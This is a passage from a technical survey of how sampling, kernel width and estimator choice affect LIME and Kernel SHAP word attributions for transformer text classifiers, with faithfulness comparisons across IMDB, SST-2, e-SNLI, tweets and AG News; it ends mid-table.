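where $d$ is the number of distinct words, $\nu$ is the kernel width and the symbol $\gtrsim$ hides a numerical constant. At the default width of 0.25 the exponential factor is $e^{160}$, or about $3 \times 10^{69}$. For a text of twenty distinct words, $d^9$ contributes another $5 \times 10^{11}$, so the guarantee begins somewhere beyond $10^{81}$ samples.

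The theorem gives a number of samples that is enough for every bounded model, however erratic, so it does not show that LIME fails with 5,000. The bound is also very loose. A text of twenty distinct words has only 1,048,575 shortened versions, and running the model on all of them would give the target exactly. For "not very good" the formula still requires more than $10^{73}$ samples, although 5,000 already produce the small standard errors above. Much of the excess comes from the exponential factor, which is the twentieth power of $1/0.0003$, where 0.0003 is the weight that LIME gives to an empty text. Most sampled texts have far larger weights. The theorem also assumes a classifier that reads a vector of word frequencies, not a sequence of tokens. It is best read as a proof that the scores converge, and the sample size that a transformer needs has to be found by experiment.

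In *Are Your Explanations Reliable?*, Burger, Chen and Le (2023) explained the same predictions by BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, using between 1,000 and 7,000 samples. They compared each ranking of words with the one from the default 5,000 samples. The average similarity was 71.5% on IMDB reviews, against 82.0% and 84.0% on their two other datasets. Below 4,000 samples on IMDB, even slight changes in the sample size produced clearly different explanations. Above that, the rankings changed less and extra samples brought diminishing returns. Rankings were less stable for longer texts, which makes sense because the same number of samples has to determine more coefficients.

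These percentages measure agreement between two noisy estimates, since the 5,000-sample explanation is itself one random draw. A similarity of 71.5% therefore doesn't show how far either ranking is from LIME's target. The result still casts doubt on studies that ran LIME with very few samples. Burger and colleagues argue that earlier work greatly overestimated LIME's instability because it used 500 samples.

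They also tested small changes in wording. In a description of symptoms that a model classified as peptic ulcers, replacing "gets" with "becomes" and "regularly" with "consistently" moved "joint" (in "joint pain") from third to eleventh in LIME's ranking, while the predicted disease stayed the same. Sampling noise may explain part of this shift, since they tried many replacements and kept the ones that changed the explanation most. The shift may also be partly real, because a transformer can process "joint pain" differently when the surrounding words change.

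Selecting a few top features can also cause instability. In *S-LIME*, Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021) explained one prediction 100 times, using 1,000 samples and selecting five features each time. Only three features appeared in every explanation, and even their order varied. The model was a random forest trained on tabular breast cancer data, so the numbers do not carry over to text. But the cause applies generally, because when two features have nearly equal scores, a small error decides which one is selected.

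Their remedy is to let the data determine the sample size. The Lasso adds features one at a time, each time choosing the one most correlated with what the surrogate has not yet explained. Zhou and colleagues test at each step whether the leading candidate would probably still beat the runner-up on a fresh sample. If the test gives a p-value of $p$ and the user wants $\alpha$, the next attempt uses

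$$n' = n \left(\frac{z_\alpha}{z_p}\right)^2$$

samples, where $z_\alpha$ and $z_p$ are the corresponding cut-offs of a normal distribution. With $n = 1{,}000$, $p = 0.2$ and $\alpha = 0.05$, that is about 3,800. When two features matter equally no sample size will separate them, so the procedure needs an upper limit. A review that calls a film both "superb" and "beautiful" could easily produce such a tie.

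Drawing more samples, or choosing them better, doesn't help with the choice of kernel width, because the scores converge to different values at different widths. With enough samples, the word "came" would have a stable score at any one width, but the sign of that score changes as the kernel widens. Mardaoui and Garreau consider the default width of 0.25 unsatisfactory in many respects.

A narrower kernel also makes the first error worse. In a text of twenty distinct words, a sample missing half of them has a weight of 0.50 at the default width but only 0.014 at a width of 0.1. LIME removes half the words or more in 55% of its samples, so at the narrower width more than half of the model runs contribute almost nothing. A user who narrows the kernel to stay closer to the original text therefore also needs more samples.

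### Why Kernel SHAP should sample coalitions in pairs

Which coalitions Kernel SHAP samples can matter as much as how many. Suppose it evaluates only two of the six intermediate coalitions of "not very good": "not" alone and "good" alone. It always includes the outputs for the empty text (0.5) and the full review (0.2), so the three scores must add up to −0.3. "Not" alone gives 0.3, for a score of −0.2, and "good" alone gives 0.9, for a score of +0.4. The score for "very" must then be −0.5. The scores add up correctly, but the largest in magnitude belongs to "very", the one word that never affects the model's output.

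Paired sampling fixes this by also evaluating the complement of each sampled coalition, here "very good" and "not very". Least squares then takes the same midpoints as it did with all six coalitions, −0.45 and +0.15, which leaves 0 for "very". In this example, four of the six coalitions are enough to give the exact Shapley values.

Fumagalli and colleagues explain in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* why pairing works. They split the value function into an odd part and an even part,

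$$v_{\text{odd}}(S) = \frac{v(S) - v(D \setminus S)}{2}, \qquad v_{\text{even}}(S) = \frac{v(S) + v(D \setminus S)}{2},$$

where $D \setminus S$ contains the words that are missing from $S$. Shapley values depend only on the odd part. For the example, the two parts are as follows.

| Words kept | Complement | Odd part | Even part |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | not, very, good | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| not | very, good | −0.30 | 0.60 |
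| very | not, good | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| good | not, very | 0.30 | 0.60 |

The odd part is a weighted sum. It starts at 0.15 for the empty text, and adding "not", "very" or "good" changes it by −0.45, 0 or +0.15 respectively, which are the Shapley values. The output for an unpaired sample also includes the even part. Adding "not" to the empty text lowers the odd part by 0.45 and raises the even part by 0.25, so the output falls by only 0.20, and a regression on that one coalition cannot separate the two changes. If the sample also includes the complement, the even part cancels when one output is subtracted from the other, because it has the same value in both.

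The odd part is a weighted sum whenever words interact at most in pairs, as "not" and "good" do. Mayer and Wüthrich (2025), in *Shapley Values*, prove that paired Kernel SHAP then gives exact Shapley values for a sentence of $d$ words once it has sampled $d - 1$ linearly independent coalitions and their complements. A twenty-word sentence needs 38 coalitions out of more than a million.

This result does not hold when three tokens interact. In the earlier example "hardly unwatchable", the output drops by 0.6 only when the tokens "hardly", "unwatch" and "able" are all present, so each has a Shapley value of −0.2. If Kernel SHAP samples "hardly" alone, "unwatch" alone and their two complements, it returns scores of −0.3, −0.3 and 0. It gets all three scores right only if it also samples the third pair, "able" alone and its complement.

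However, pairing halves the number of independent draws in a fixed number of model runs. Fumagalli and colleagues therefore do not claim that it is always better, although unpaired sampling did worse on every dataset in their tests with 10,000 runs.

When interactions involve more than two features, the error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of samples, so halving it takes four times as many samples. Covert and Lee had conjectured this rate for Kernel SHAP, and Mayer and Wüthrich proved it. Mayer and Wüthrich also derived a formula for the size of the error and checked it on a small function of four features, with 1,000 repetitions at each of five sample sizes. The formula matched the observed spread even at the smallest size, 256 samples. Its inputs can be estimated from a single run of Kernel SHAP, so software could print an error bar beside each word's score.

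### Better samples and richer surrogates

Standard Kernel SHAP draws coalitions in proportion to the Shapley kernel. For a sentence of twenty words, about 30% of the draws keep only one word or remove only one, and under 3% keep exactly ten. Leverage-score sampling instead draws coalitions in proportion to their leverage scores, which measure how strongly a coalition's output can influence the fitted regression. For Kernel SHAP, a coalition $S$ from a sentence of $d$ words has a score of $1/\binom{d}{|S|}$, which makes every size from 1 to 19 words equally likely in the twenty-word sentence. Coalitions with one word kept or removed make up 11% of these draws, and those with ten words make up 5%. The regression reweights each draw to compensate, so it still estimates the Shapley values.

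This scheme has a more useful guarantee than LIME's. *PolySHAP* (Fumagalli, Witter and Musco, 2026) restates a theorem by Musco and Witter. For a fixed tolerance and failure probability, a number of runs that grows roughly as $d \log d$ is enough to bring the surrogate's weighted squared error close to the lowest that any surrogate of the same form can reach. The theorem bounds the surrogate's overall error, not the error in each word's score, so it can't be compared directly with the $d^9$ in LIME's bound. The surrogate's error can still be large if even the best weighted sum fits the model badly.

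PolySHAP therefore replaces the weighted sum with a polynomial, which has extra terms for words that occur together. Once it has fitted the polynomial, it divides each joint term equally among the words involved:

$$\phi_i = \beta_i + \sum_{T \ni i} \frac{\beta_T}{|T|}.$$

Here $\beta_i$ is the coefficient of word $i$ alone and $\beta_T$ is that of a group of words $T$. In "not very good", the word "not" has a coefficient of −0.2 and shares a joint term of −0.5 equally with "good", so its score is −0.2 − 0.5/2 = −0.45. With twenty words, a second-order polynomial (single words and pairs) has 210 coefficients and a third-order one has 1,350. The method needs more model runs than there are coefficients, so high orders soon require too many runs for long texts.

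*PolySHAP* proves that paired Kernel SHAP returns exactly the same scores as a second-order fit to the same paired sample, provided the sample is large enough to determine all the second-order coefficients. Pairing therefore gives Kernel SHAP the benefit of the 190 pair terms without fitting them. Fumagalli and colleagues observed in experiments that a third-order fit also matches a fourth-order one, and conjectured that the pattern continues. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* proves the conjecture. Going from an odd order to the next even one adds only even terms, which do not affect the Shapley values, so the third order is the first that improves on paired Kernel SHAP.

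The same paper compares estimators on DistilBERT, a transformer, fine-tuned for sentiment and given 14-token excerpts from IMDB reviews. Each excerpt has 16,384 coalitions, few enough to evaluate in full, so every estimate can be compared with the exact Shapley values. The table gives the mean squared error after 1,440 model runs, averaged over 30 predictions.

| Estimator | How it works | Error (× 10⁻⁵) |
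|---|---|---|
| RegressionMSR | fits decision trees, then corrects for what they miss | 3.1 |
| OddSHAP | uses trees to find strong odd-order interactions, then fits a regression | 4.6 |
| LeverageSHAP | paired Kernel SHAP with leverage-score sampling | 7.7 |
| PolySHAP | third-order polynomial | 8.0 |
| Permutation sampling | averages over random orders of the tokens | 62 |
| FFD-RD | fixed design that ignores interactions of five or more tokens | 160 |

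LeverageSHAP's error corresponds to a typical deviation of about 0.009 per token, in the units of the model's output. Permutation sampling has eight times the squared error. At the usual rate of improvement, it would need about 11,600 runs to match LeverageSHAP, which is almost enough to evaluate every coalition. The third-order polynomial is no more accurate at this budget, presumably because it has 469 coefficients and only about three runs for each.

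FFD-RD beat the other methods on most of the tree-based models in the same benchmark but did badly on DistilBERT. Fumagalli and colleagues attribute this to interactions among five or more features, which are negligible in the tree models but not in the neural networks. An estimator's results on tabular data are therefore a poor guide to its results on a language model.

The ranking also depends on the number of runs. At 1,440 runs, OddSHAP's error was 40% lower than LeverageSHAP's. At 10,000 runs, it was at least six times lower on every model in the comparison, because the larger sample lets OddSHAP fit more interactions. When OddSHAP included too many interactions, it overfit and its error rose again.

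Scores with small errors can still give an unreliable list of top words. When *PolySHAP* measured how many of the five highest-scored features each estimator found, DistilBERT was among the models that needed more runs than small tabular ones. The benchmark also covers only the first of the two errors, the gap between the estimate and the exact Shapley values. It removes tokens by substituting a fixed reference value, and an estimate can match the exact values for that rule even if the rule produces texts the model was never trained to handle.

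### What the libraries do by default

Few users choose a sample size themselves, so many published scores depend on the defaults. The original LIME package draws 5,000 samples whatever the length of the text. Kernel SHAP in the SHAP package uses $2d + 2048$ runs, most of which don't depend on length either. The number of samples per word therefore falls quickly as texts get longer.

| Default setting | Samples, 20 words | Per word | Samples, 200 words | Per word |
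|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, original package | 5,000 | 250 | 5,000 | 25 |
| Kernel SHAP, SHAP library | 2,088 | 104 | 2,448 | 12 |
| LIME, Interpreto | 100 | 5 | 100 | 0.5 |

The DistilBERT benchmark used about 100 runs per token. SHAP's default matches that for an SST-2 sentence but gives only about an eighth as many runs per token for a typical IMDB review. Interpreto's default gives 100 samples, which cannot determine 200 coefficients without a penalty or another restriction. A study that runs one library at its defaults on both datasets may find less faithful scores on the longer texts, and the cause may be the sampling rather than the task.

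The SHAP library also changed how many features it keeps by default, switching to ten in version 0.47. Earlier versions used a statistical criterion to choose the number whenever they had evaluated fewer than 20% of the coalitions, which is always the case for a twenty-word sentence with 2,088 samples. The same script can therefore return different scores under two versions of the library, and a paper that reports neither the version nor the setting is hard to reproduce. For short texts with at most eight features, the R package kernelshap avoids sampling by evaluating every coalition. For longer texts, it combines exact calculation with paired sampling.

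### Several estimators share the name SHAP

A paper that reports results for "SHAP" may not have run Kernel SHAP. The SHAP library's general interface lets users choose an algorithm, and its documentation lists the options as permutation, partition, tree, linear or automatic. Kernel SHAP is not among them, and users have to call it by name.

Permutation SHAP adds the words in a random order, records how the output changes at each step, then repeats this in reverse order and averages each word's two scores. For "not very good", the original order gives −0.2 for "not", 0 for "very" and −0.1 for "good", and the reverse order gives −0.7, 0 and +0.4. The averages, −0.45, 0 and +0.15, are the exact Shapley values. Mayer and Wüthrich prove that one order and its reverse are enough to get exact values when words interact at most in pairs.

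They also found that if a text contains two groups of words that do not interact with each other, permutation SHAP gives each group the right total from the first order onwards, while paired Kernel SHAP may shift some of one group's score to the other. In their example with five features, the first feature had an exact value of −0.815. Permutation SHAP recovered it with one pair of orders, while Kernel SHAP gave −0.859 with 100 paired samples. But the single pair of orders was far off for the features with more complicated interactions, giving 1.48 for one whose exact value was 0.60. In another test, with ten features, paired Kernel SHAP was more accurate than permutation SHAP for the same number of model runs, in line with the DistilBERT results.

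Partition SHAP computes Owen values, as SHAP's source code notes, and these equal Shapley values only in special cases. It arranges the tokens in a tree of nested groups and considers only orders in which each group's tokens are added one directly after another. According to SHAP's *Exact explainer*, the time needed to compute exact Owen values grows with the square of the number of features if the tree is balanced, whereas the time for exact Shapley values doubles with every added feature.

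The tokens of "hardly unwatchable" show how far the estimators can differ on one model. In the table, Partition SHAP groups "unwatch" with "able".

| Estimator | hardly | unwatch | able |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Shapley values | −0.20 | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| Kernel SHAP, two of the three pairs | −0.30 | −0.30 | 0 |
| Permutation SHAP, one order and its reverse | −0.30 | 0 | −0.30 |
| Partition SHAP | −0.30 | −0.15 | −0.15 |

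Kernel and permutation SHAP are wrong here because they have had too few runs, and both will reach −0.20 with more. Partition SHAP has already converged, so only a different tree would change its scores. If the tree grouped "hardly" with "unwatch" instead, "able" would get the −0.30. For this phrase, the first tree is arguably better than the Shapley values because it gives the two words equal totals. But the scores then assume that tree, and many users will never have looked at it, since SHAP by default takes it from the component that removes the tokens.

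The difference matters when reading the literature, because the widely used toolkit *ferret* (Attanasio, Pastor and colleagues, 2022) reports Partition SHAP simply as "SHAP". The paper mentions the choice in an appendix. Its main example is the sentence "Great movie for a great nap!", which a multilingual version of RoBERTa rates as positive with probability 0.92. Partition SHAP gives each "great" a score of +0.35 for the positive class. LIME gives them −0.07 and −0.24 and ranks "nap" highest, at +0.17. Partition SHAP does much better than LIME on removal tests, with a comprehensiveness of 0.41 against 0.01 and a sufficiency of 0.09 against 0.53.

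Attanasio and colleagues conclude that SHAP reflects the model's workings best, and they report a similar result averaged over ten hateful posts. These results support Partition SHAP on a handful of texts, but they are not evidence for Kernel SHAP. They are also weak evidence against LIME, because a single explanation of one sentence cannot show whether LIME's target was wrong or its estimate was too noisy. Repeating the LIME run with other random seeds and a larger sample would distinguish the two. If the negative scores for "great" persisted, the target would be the problem.

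## Faithfulness compared across entailment, film reviews, tweets and news topics

Comparing LIME's faithfulness across tasks requires keeping the model and the test the same and changing only the dataset. Atanasova and colleagues did this in 2020 with BERT-base (110 million parameters) and three datasets.

| Dataset | Labels | Tokens per text | Training texts | Test texts | BERT's F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
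| e-SNLI (entailment) | 3 | 27 | 549,367 | 9,824 | 0.89 |
| Film reviews | 2 | 835 | 1,399 | 199 | 0.86 |
| Tweets (sentiment) | 3 | 21 | 21,983 | 2,748 | 0.78 |

They trained five BERT models per dataset, each from a different random seed. For every attribution method, they masked tokens in steps of 10% and computed the threshold-performance area described in the first section. The next table gives this area based on the remaining F1, where lower is better. The number after ± is the standard deviation across the five models.

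| Method | e-SNLI | Film reviews | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 56.1 ± 0.7 | 49.3 ± 1.9 | 56.5 ± 2.4 |
| LIME | 48.1 ± 10.8 | 59.0 ± 13.7 | 42.2 ± 7.9 |
| Shapley value sampling | 56.1 ± 0.7 | 65.8 ± 11.8 | 53.0 ± 4.2 |
| Occlusion | 55.2 ± 3.8 | 69.0 ± 6.2 | 52.2 ± 4.3 |
| Gradient × input | 37.1 ± 2.3 | 50.2 ± 8.9 | 37.0 ± 2.7 |

Occlusion blanks out one token at a time, similar to leave-one-out. Gradient × input multiplies a token's gradient by its embedding and uses the length of the resulting vector as the score. Gradient × input had the lowest area of any method on e-SNLI and tweets. It did better than LIME even though the test masks tokens, much as LIME does, and should therefore favour LIME over gradients. When Atanasova and colleagues averaged the vector's entries instead of taking its length, the area on e-SNLI rose from 37.1 to 57.0, slightly worse than random.

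LIME beat random scores by 14 points on tweets and 8 on e-SNLI, but did 10 points worse than random on film reviews. The standard error of LIME's average, which is its spread across the five models divided by $\sqrt{5}$, is 3.5 points on tweets, 4.8 on e-SNLI and 6.1 on reviews. Only the difference on tweets is clearly larger than its error, so LIME may be no different from random on the other two datasets.

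LIME's large spread on e-SNLI is odd. The gradient method varied by only 2.3 points across the same five models, so the models respond to masking in similar ways. Sampling noise in individual explanations should mostly average out over 9,824 test pairs, so something more systematic must have differed between the five LIME runs.

LIME may have done better on tweets than on entailment because of the number of samples it used, not because of the task. Atanasova and colleagues do not state that number, but they report how much computation each method used. LIME used 48 times as much as occlusion on tweets and 6 times as much on reviews, but only 0.4 times as much on e-SNLI. Occlusion runs the model about once per token for each class. If the figures are comparable, LIME ran the model roughly once per token or less on e-SNLI, which is too few runs to estimate each token's score reliably.

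The study did not test Kernel SHAP, only Shapley value sampling, which estimates the same values. The sampling result on e-SNLI is also suspect, because its average and spread (56.05 ± 0.71) are identical to those of random scores. Yet the Shapley scores matched the annotators' highlights with an average precision of 0.51, against 0.30 for random scores. A copying error in the table is a likely explanation, and if there was one, the study has no usable result for Shapley values on entailment.

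### Comparing tasks requires a baseline for each one

LIME's areas of 59.0 on reviews and 48.1 on e-SNLI are on different scales, because the possible range of the area depends on the F1 scores before masking and after every token is masked. A fully masked text contains no evidence, so a model can do little better than give every text the same label. This yields an F1 of 0.33 with two equally common labels and 0.17 with three. Untrained copies of the models had almost exactly these scores.

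Suppose an ideal ranking made F1 drop to this floor at the first 10% step. The area would then be about 36 on reviews and about 20 on the other two datasets. One can use this value to express how much of the possible improvement over random scores a method achieves:

$$\text{share} = \frac{A_{\text{random}} - A_{\text{method}}}{A_{\text{random}} - A_{\text{ideal}}}.$$

| Dataset | Random area | Ideal area | LIME's share | Gradient × input's share |
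|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 56.1 | 20.3 | 22% | 53% |
| Film reviews | 49.3 | 35.9 | −73% | −7% |
| Tweets | 56.5 | 20.2 | 39% | 53% |

The ideal area is approximate because masking can push a model towards wrong labels and take F1 below the floor. The gradient method achieves the same share of the ideal area on entailment and tweets, but LIME achieves a smaller share on entailment than on tweets.

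The same problem affects comparisons between models. Atanasova and colleagues also tested an LSTM, an older type of network that reads a text one token at a time. Its F1 on film reviews was only 0.57 before any masking, so its area could range only from about 34 to 56. LIME's area for the LSTM was 44.4, near the middle of that range, although it looks much better than the 59.0 for BERT and better than the random score of 49.3. The study gives one random score per dataset for all its architectures, so the LSTM has no separate baseline.

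Agreement with annotators should also be compared with a random baseline, because it depends on how many tokens the annotators marked. They marked about half of the tokens in a tweet but only 7% of those in a film review, so random scores reached an average precision of 0.57 on tweets and 0.08 on reviews. LIME reached 0.75 on tweets and 0.13 on reviews, which is slightly better on the reviews relative to random scores.

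### Why the result on film reviews is so weak

None of the nine methods beat random scores on the film reviews by more than 0.2 points, so the poor result is not specific to LIME. Atanasova and colleagues suspect that the reviews are harder to explain because they are long. The evidence in a long review is also redundant.

On this dataset, even a good ranking of tokens can't score much better than a random one. The random area is only 13 points above the ideal one, compared with 36 points on the other two datasets. BERT's performance fell quickly whichever tokens were missing, perhaps because reviews full of mask tokens were unlike anything it had seen in training.

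This can explain why the gradient methods scored about the same as random. It cannot explain why occlusion and Shapley value sampling scored 16 to 20 points worse. Several other causes are plausible, but most of them would also pull a method towards the random score instead of below it:

- BERT reads at most 512 tokens, so it never sees nearly 40% of an average review. If the test also masks tokens beyond that limit, some of the masking has no effect, but this would weaken a random ranking as well.
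- LIME's default of 5,000 samples gives about ten per token for a text of 512 tokens. The previous section showed that so few samples produce noisy scores. But occlusion involves no sampling at all, and it did worst.
- With 199 test reviews, a single F1 value has a standard error of about 3 points. That makes small differences meaningless but is not enough to account for occlusion's deficit of 20.

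Ties between token scores could make a method score below a random ranking. Masking one token in 500 barely changes a confident prediction, so many tokens in a review have almost the same occlusion score. If the software orders tied tokens by position, the test masks one continuous stretch of the review and leaves the other sentences intact, whereas random masking damages every sentence. BERT could then still classify the review correctly with more tokens masked under occlusion's ranking than under a random one. The same could happen with LIME, whose scores for a long text are also close together. The published results do not show whether it did.

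Other evidence suggests that LIME can do better on long reviews. DeYoung and colleagues, who also used film reviews and BERT, found that LIME's comprehensiveness was about three times that of random scores. They measured how much the model's probability dropped after they removed up to half of the tokens, whereas the area also covers steps where almost none of the review is left.

### How LIME has the best average on e-SNLI without the best faithfulness

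LIME has the highest overall average on e-SNLI, at 0.809, just ahead of gradient × input at 0.796. The average covers five properties, each rescaled to between 0 and 1. Faithfulness is only one of them, so LIME's lead does not mean it is the most faithful method for entailment.

LIME's position is mainly due to two of the other properties. One is how well a method's scores predict the model's confidence. LIME's scores carry this information because LIME fits its surrogate to the model's probabilities. The other is consistency between models, which means that if two BERT models trained from different seeds have similar internal activations on a text, their explanations should also be similar. The correlation between activation similarity and explanation similarity was 0.52 for LIME and at most 0.36 for any other method. The fifth property, consistency between texts, applies the same idea to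 pairs of texts within one model.

LIME was well behind gradient × input on faithfulness and on agreement with annotators. The pattern was reversed on the tweets, where LIME's faithfulness was clearly better than random but its overall average of 0.553 ranked seventh of the nine methods. The average may help someone who values all five properties equally, but a developer can't use it to tell whether LIME has found the words that the model depends on.

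### SHAP and LIME on SST-2, IMDB and AG News

More recent comparisons use news instead of tweets and entailment. AG News consists of short news items on four topics: world, sports, business, and science and technology. Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025), in *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers*, tested BERT-base on AG News and two sentiment datasets. They report results for "SHAP" without naming the estimator, so these results can't be attributed to Kernel SHAP. Unlike many studies, they also report random scores for every dataset.

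| Dataset | Comprehensiveness, random | Comprehensiveness, SHAP | Sufficiency, random | Sufficiency, SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 0.070 | 0.219 | 0.279 | 0.149 |
| IMDB | 0.039 | 0.178 | 0.302 | 0.179 |
| AG News | 0.020 | 0.163 | 0.296 | 0.160 |

SHAP's advantage over random scores is nearly the same on SST-2, IMDB and AG News, at 0.149, 0.139 and 0.143 in comprehensiveness and 0.130, 0.123 and 0.136 in sufficiency. Its comprehensiveness is about a quarter lower on AG News than on SST-2 before the random scores are subtracted, but subtracting them removes nearly all of that difference.

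Dividing by the random score instead of subtracting it would reverse the order, because SHAP's comprehensiveness is 3 times the random score on SST-2 but 8 times on AG News. Subtraction seems the better choice, since a ratio can become very large just because the random score is close to zero. Either way, the figures don't support the idea that SHAP is less faithful on news topics than on sentiment.

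The random scores also differ between tasks. Eggen and colleagues kept only 20% of the tokens and compared the new predictions with the original ones. When they chose the 20% at random, the F1 between the two sets of predictions was 0.75 on AG News but only 0.57 on IMDB. A news item about a football match probably has many words that identify its topic, so almost any few of them are enough. The same redundancy explains why removing random tokens from AG News has so little effect.

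These scores are not comparable with comprehensiveness scores in other studies. Eggen and colleagues use removal levels of 0, 10, 20 and 50%, and their formula divides the sum of the four drops by five. Removing 0% changes nothing, so only three drops can add to the sum, and the highest possible score is 0.6.

On SST-2 sentences of up to 15 tokens, exact Shapley values had a comprehensiveness of 0.215 and SHAP's estimates had 0.216, so a better estimator would not have improved comprehensiveness on such short texts. On IMDB, a method that combines attention weights with gradients had higher comprehensiveness than SHAP (0.236 against 0.178) but worse sufficiency (0.208 against 0.179), so neither method was clearly better on these longer reviews.

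*DeepFaith* (Guo, Ding and colleagues, 2025) includes both Kernel SHAP and LIME in a comparison that applies ten faithfulness metrics to explanations of transformer classifiers on IMDB reviews and AG News items. Two of the metrics are easy to interpret together. The deletion score is the average probability as tokens are removed from the text, highest-scored first, and lower is better. The insertion score is the average probability as tokens are added to an empty text in the same order, and higher is better.

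| Method | IMDB, deletion | IMDB, insertion | AG News, deletion | AG News, insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.638 | 0.817 | 0.285 | 0.816 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.655 | 0.819 | 0.328 | 0.897 |
| Occlusion | 0.210 | 0.760 | 0.163 | 0.811 |

Guo and colleagues do not report scores for random rankings, but the gap between their two metrics shows how much better than random a ranking is. A random ranking should score about the same on both, because removing tokens at random leaves the same kind of partial text as adding them at random. On IMDB, the gap is 0.18 for LIME, 0.16 for Kernel SHAP and 0.55 for occlusion. On AG News, it is 0.53, 0.57 and 0.65, respectively.

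LIME and Kernel SHAP scored much higher for faithfulness on AG News topics than on IMDB film reviews, but their low IMDB scores are at least partly due to using only ten samples per explanation. IMDB texts had up to 200 tokens and AG News texts up to 128, and ten samples cannot determine 200 separate scores. Occlusion, which runs the model once for every token, did well on both datasets. A fair comparison of the two tasks would need many more samples for LIME and Kernel SHAP.

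### Agreement between methods is not evidence of faithfulness

Instead of using removal tests, some researchers check whether a new method ranks tokens in the same order as established ones. Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022), in *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, examined this practice on two datasets of single texts and three of text pairs. The text pairs included MNLI, an entailment dataset like SNLI but with more varied sources, and Quora, where the task is to decide whether two questions are duplicates. The study compared LIME, with 1,000 samples, to several other methods on 500 test texts for each of three training seeds.

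Kendall's $\tau$ measures agreement between two rankings. It is the share of token pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so identical rankings score 1 and unrelated rankings average 0. The table shows LIME's agreement with Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real text. DistilBERT is a transformer with 66 million parameters, and the BiLSTM is an LSTM that reads text in both directions.

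| Dataset | Input | DistilBERT | BiLSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | single text | 0.11 | 0.65 |
| SST-2 | single text | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| MNLI | text pair | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| Quora | text pair | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| SNLI | text pair | 0.15 | 0.27 |

For the BiLSTM, the older architecture, the two methods agree much more on single texts than on text pairs. DistilBERT doesn't show this pattern, and agreement is lowest on IMDB, a single-text dataset. A $\tau$ of 0.15 means the methods put only about 58% of token pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance.

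Neely and colleagues also ran Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP, which differ from Kernel SHAP in using gradients or activations inside the model. On DistilBERT, agreement between the two was only 0.04 to 0.18, although both are meant to approximate the same values. Grad-SHAP agreed much better with Integrated Gradients, at 0.39 to 0.55, because it builds on that method. Two methods can therefore agree because they share part of their procedure, even if neither is right.

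A low Kendall's $\tau$ can also overstate how much methods differ, because $\tau$ gives every pair of tokens the same weight, including pairs in which neither token matters. For the sentence "technically, the film is about as interesting as an insurance commercial", the average $\tau$ between the methods was 0.01, yet nearly all of them highlighted "technically". Even exact methods can disagree, as leave-one-out and the Shapley value did about "good" in "not very good", because they measure different things.

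For these reasons, Neely and colleagues reject agreement as a test of an explanation. They suggest checking whether explanations match human intuition for the task, but that would test plausibility rather than faithfulness.

Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested attribution methods more directly by comparing their scores with each other and with measured effects. They studied features inside GPT-2 Small, a model with 124 million parameters. To get these features, they used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites the model's internal activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. They trained small sentiment classifiers on the features with SST-2 sentences, then used SHAP, Integrated Gradients and a version of gradient × input to score how much each feature contributed to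 the classifiers' output.

To measure a feature's real effect, they increased its activation and recorded how GPT-2's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word changed. When the classifier was a small neural network, the three methods' rankings of 116 features correlated with each other at 0.42 to 0.80, but with the size of the measured effects at only 0.20 to 0.28. When the direction of the effect also counted, the correlations with the measured effects were slightly negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

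For a linear classifier, the formulas of all three methods reduce to the same expression, so their scores agree perfectly on any data. Xie and Al-Moubayed edited sentences to change their sentiment and tested whether these scores could identify the changed features. Accuracy was 0.79 when they added a clause with a clear sentiment, but only 0.51 when they deleted the only sentiment word, where chance is 0.5. The methods agreed perfectly in both cases, so their agreement could not be used to tell which result to trust.

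The correlations with measured effects may also be low because the attribution methods explained the small classifiers, while the interventions measured GPT-2's word predictions. A score can describe the classifier accurately and still fail to predict what GPT-2 does if the two use the features differently. The experiment also used SHAP's linear and deep explainers on internal features, so it does not measure how faithful Kernel SHAP's token scores are.

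## LIME against random search on six datasets

Agreement between two attribution methods is weak evidence that either is right. Another way to evaluate a method is to have a program search for the set of tokens with the best comprehensiveness or sufficiency score, then measure how far the method falls short of it. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) did this on six datasets in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. They trained ten BERT-base models per dataset from different random seeds and used 500 test inputs per dataset. They tested LIME but not Kernel SHAP.

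Two of the datasets are SST-2 and SNLI. The other four combine a short query with a longer document. In BoolQ, the model answers a yes/no question about a passage. In FEVER, it predicts whether a text supports or refutes a claim, and in MultiRC, it predicts whether a proposed answer to a question is correct. In Evidence Inference, it predicts from a clinical trial report whether a treatment raised, lowered or did not change an outcome. For these four datasets, Hase and colleagues removed tokens only from the documents, because the query specifies what the model should look for.

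### How the searches work

Hase and colleagues computed sufficiency by keeping 5, 10, 20 and 50% of the tokens, and comprehensiveness by removing the same shares. For each size, random search draws sets of exactly that size, runs the model on each one and returns the set with the best score. Parallel Local Search, which they introduced, improves its guesses step by step:

1. Start ten searches, each from a random set of the required size.
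2. In each search, swap a selected token for an unselected one, so that the new set is one that none of the ten searches has tried.
3. Run the model on the new set and adopt it only if it scores better than the current one.
4. Stop after 100 runs per search and return the best set.

Both methods therefore use 1,000 model runs per size. That is more than enough to try all 693 sets across the four sizes for an eleven-token sentence, but a 120-token passage has about 3.7 billion sets of six tokens and $10^{35}$ sets of sixty. Hase and colleagues used the 500 shortest SST-2 test sentences so they could also find the true optimum by checking every set.

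They ran LIME with its default kernel but 996 samples instead of the usual 5,000. To remove a token, their version blocks the model's attention to it instead of deleting it.

### The scores

The table gives the results for normally trained models in percentage points, so 82.2 corresponds to 0.822 in earlier sections. The SST-2 figures come from the paper's supplement. Document length does not include the query.

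| Dataset | Tokens | Compr., LIME | Compr., random search | Compr., local search | Suff., LIME | Suff., random search | Suff., local search |
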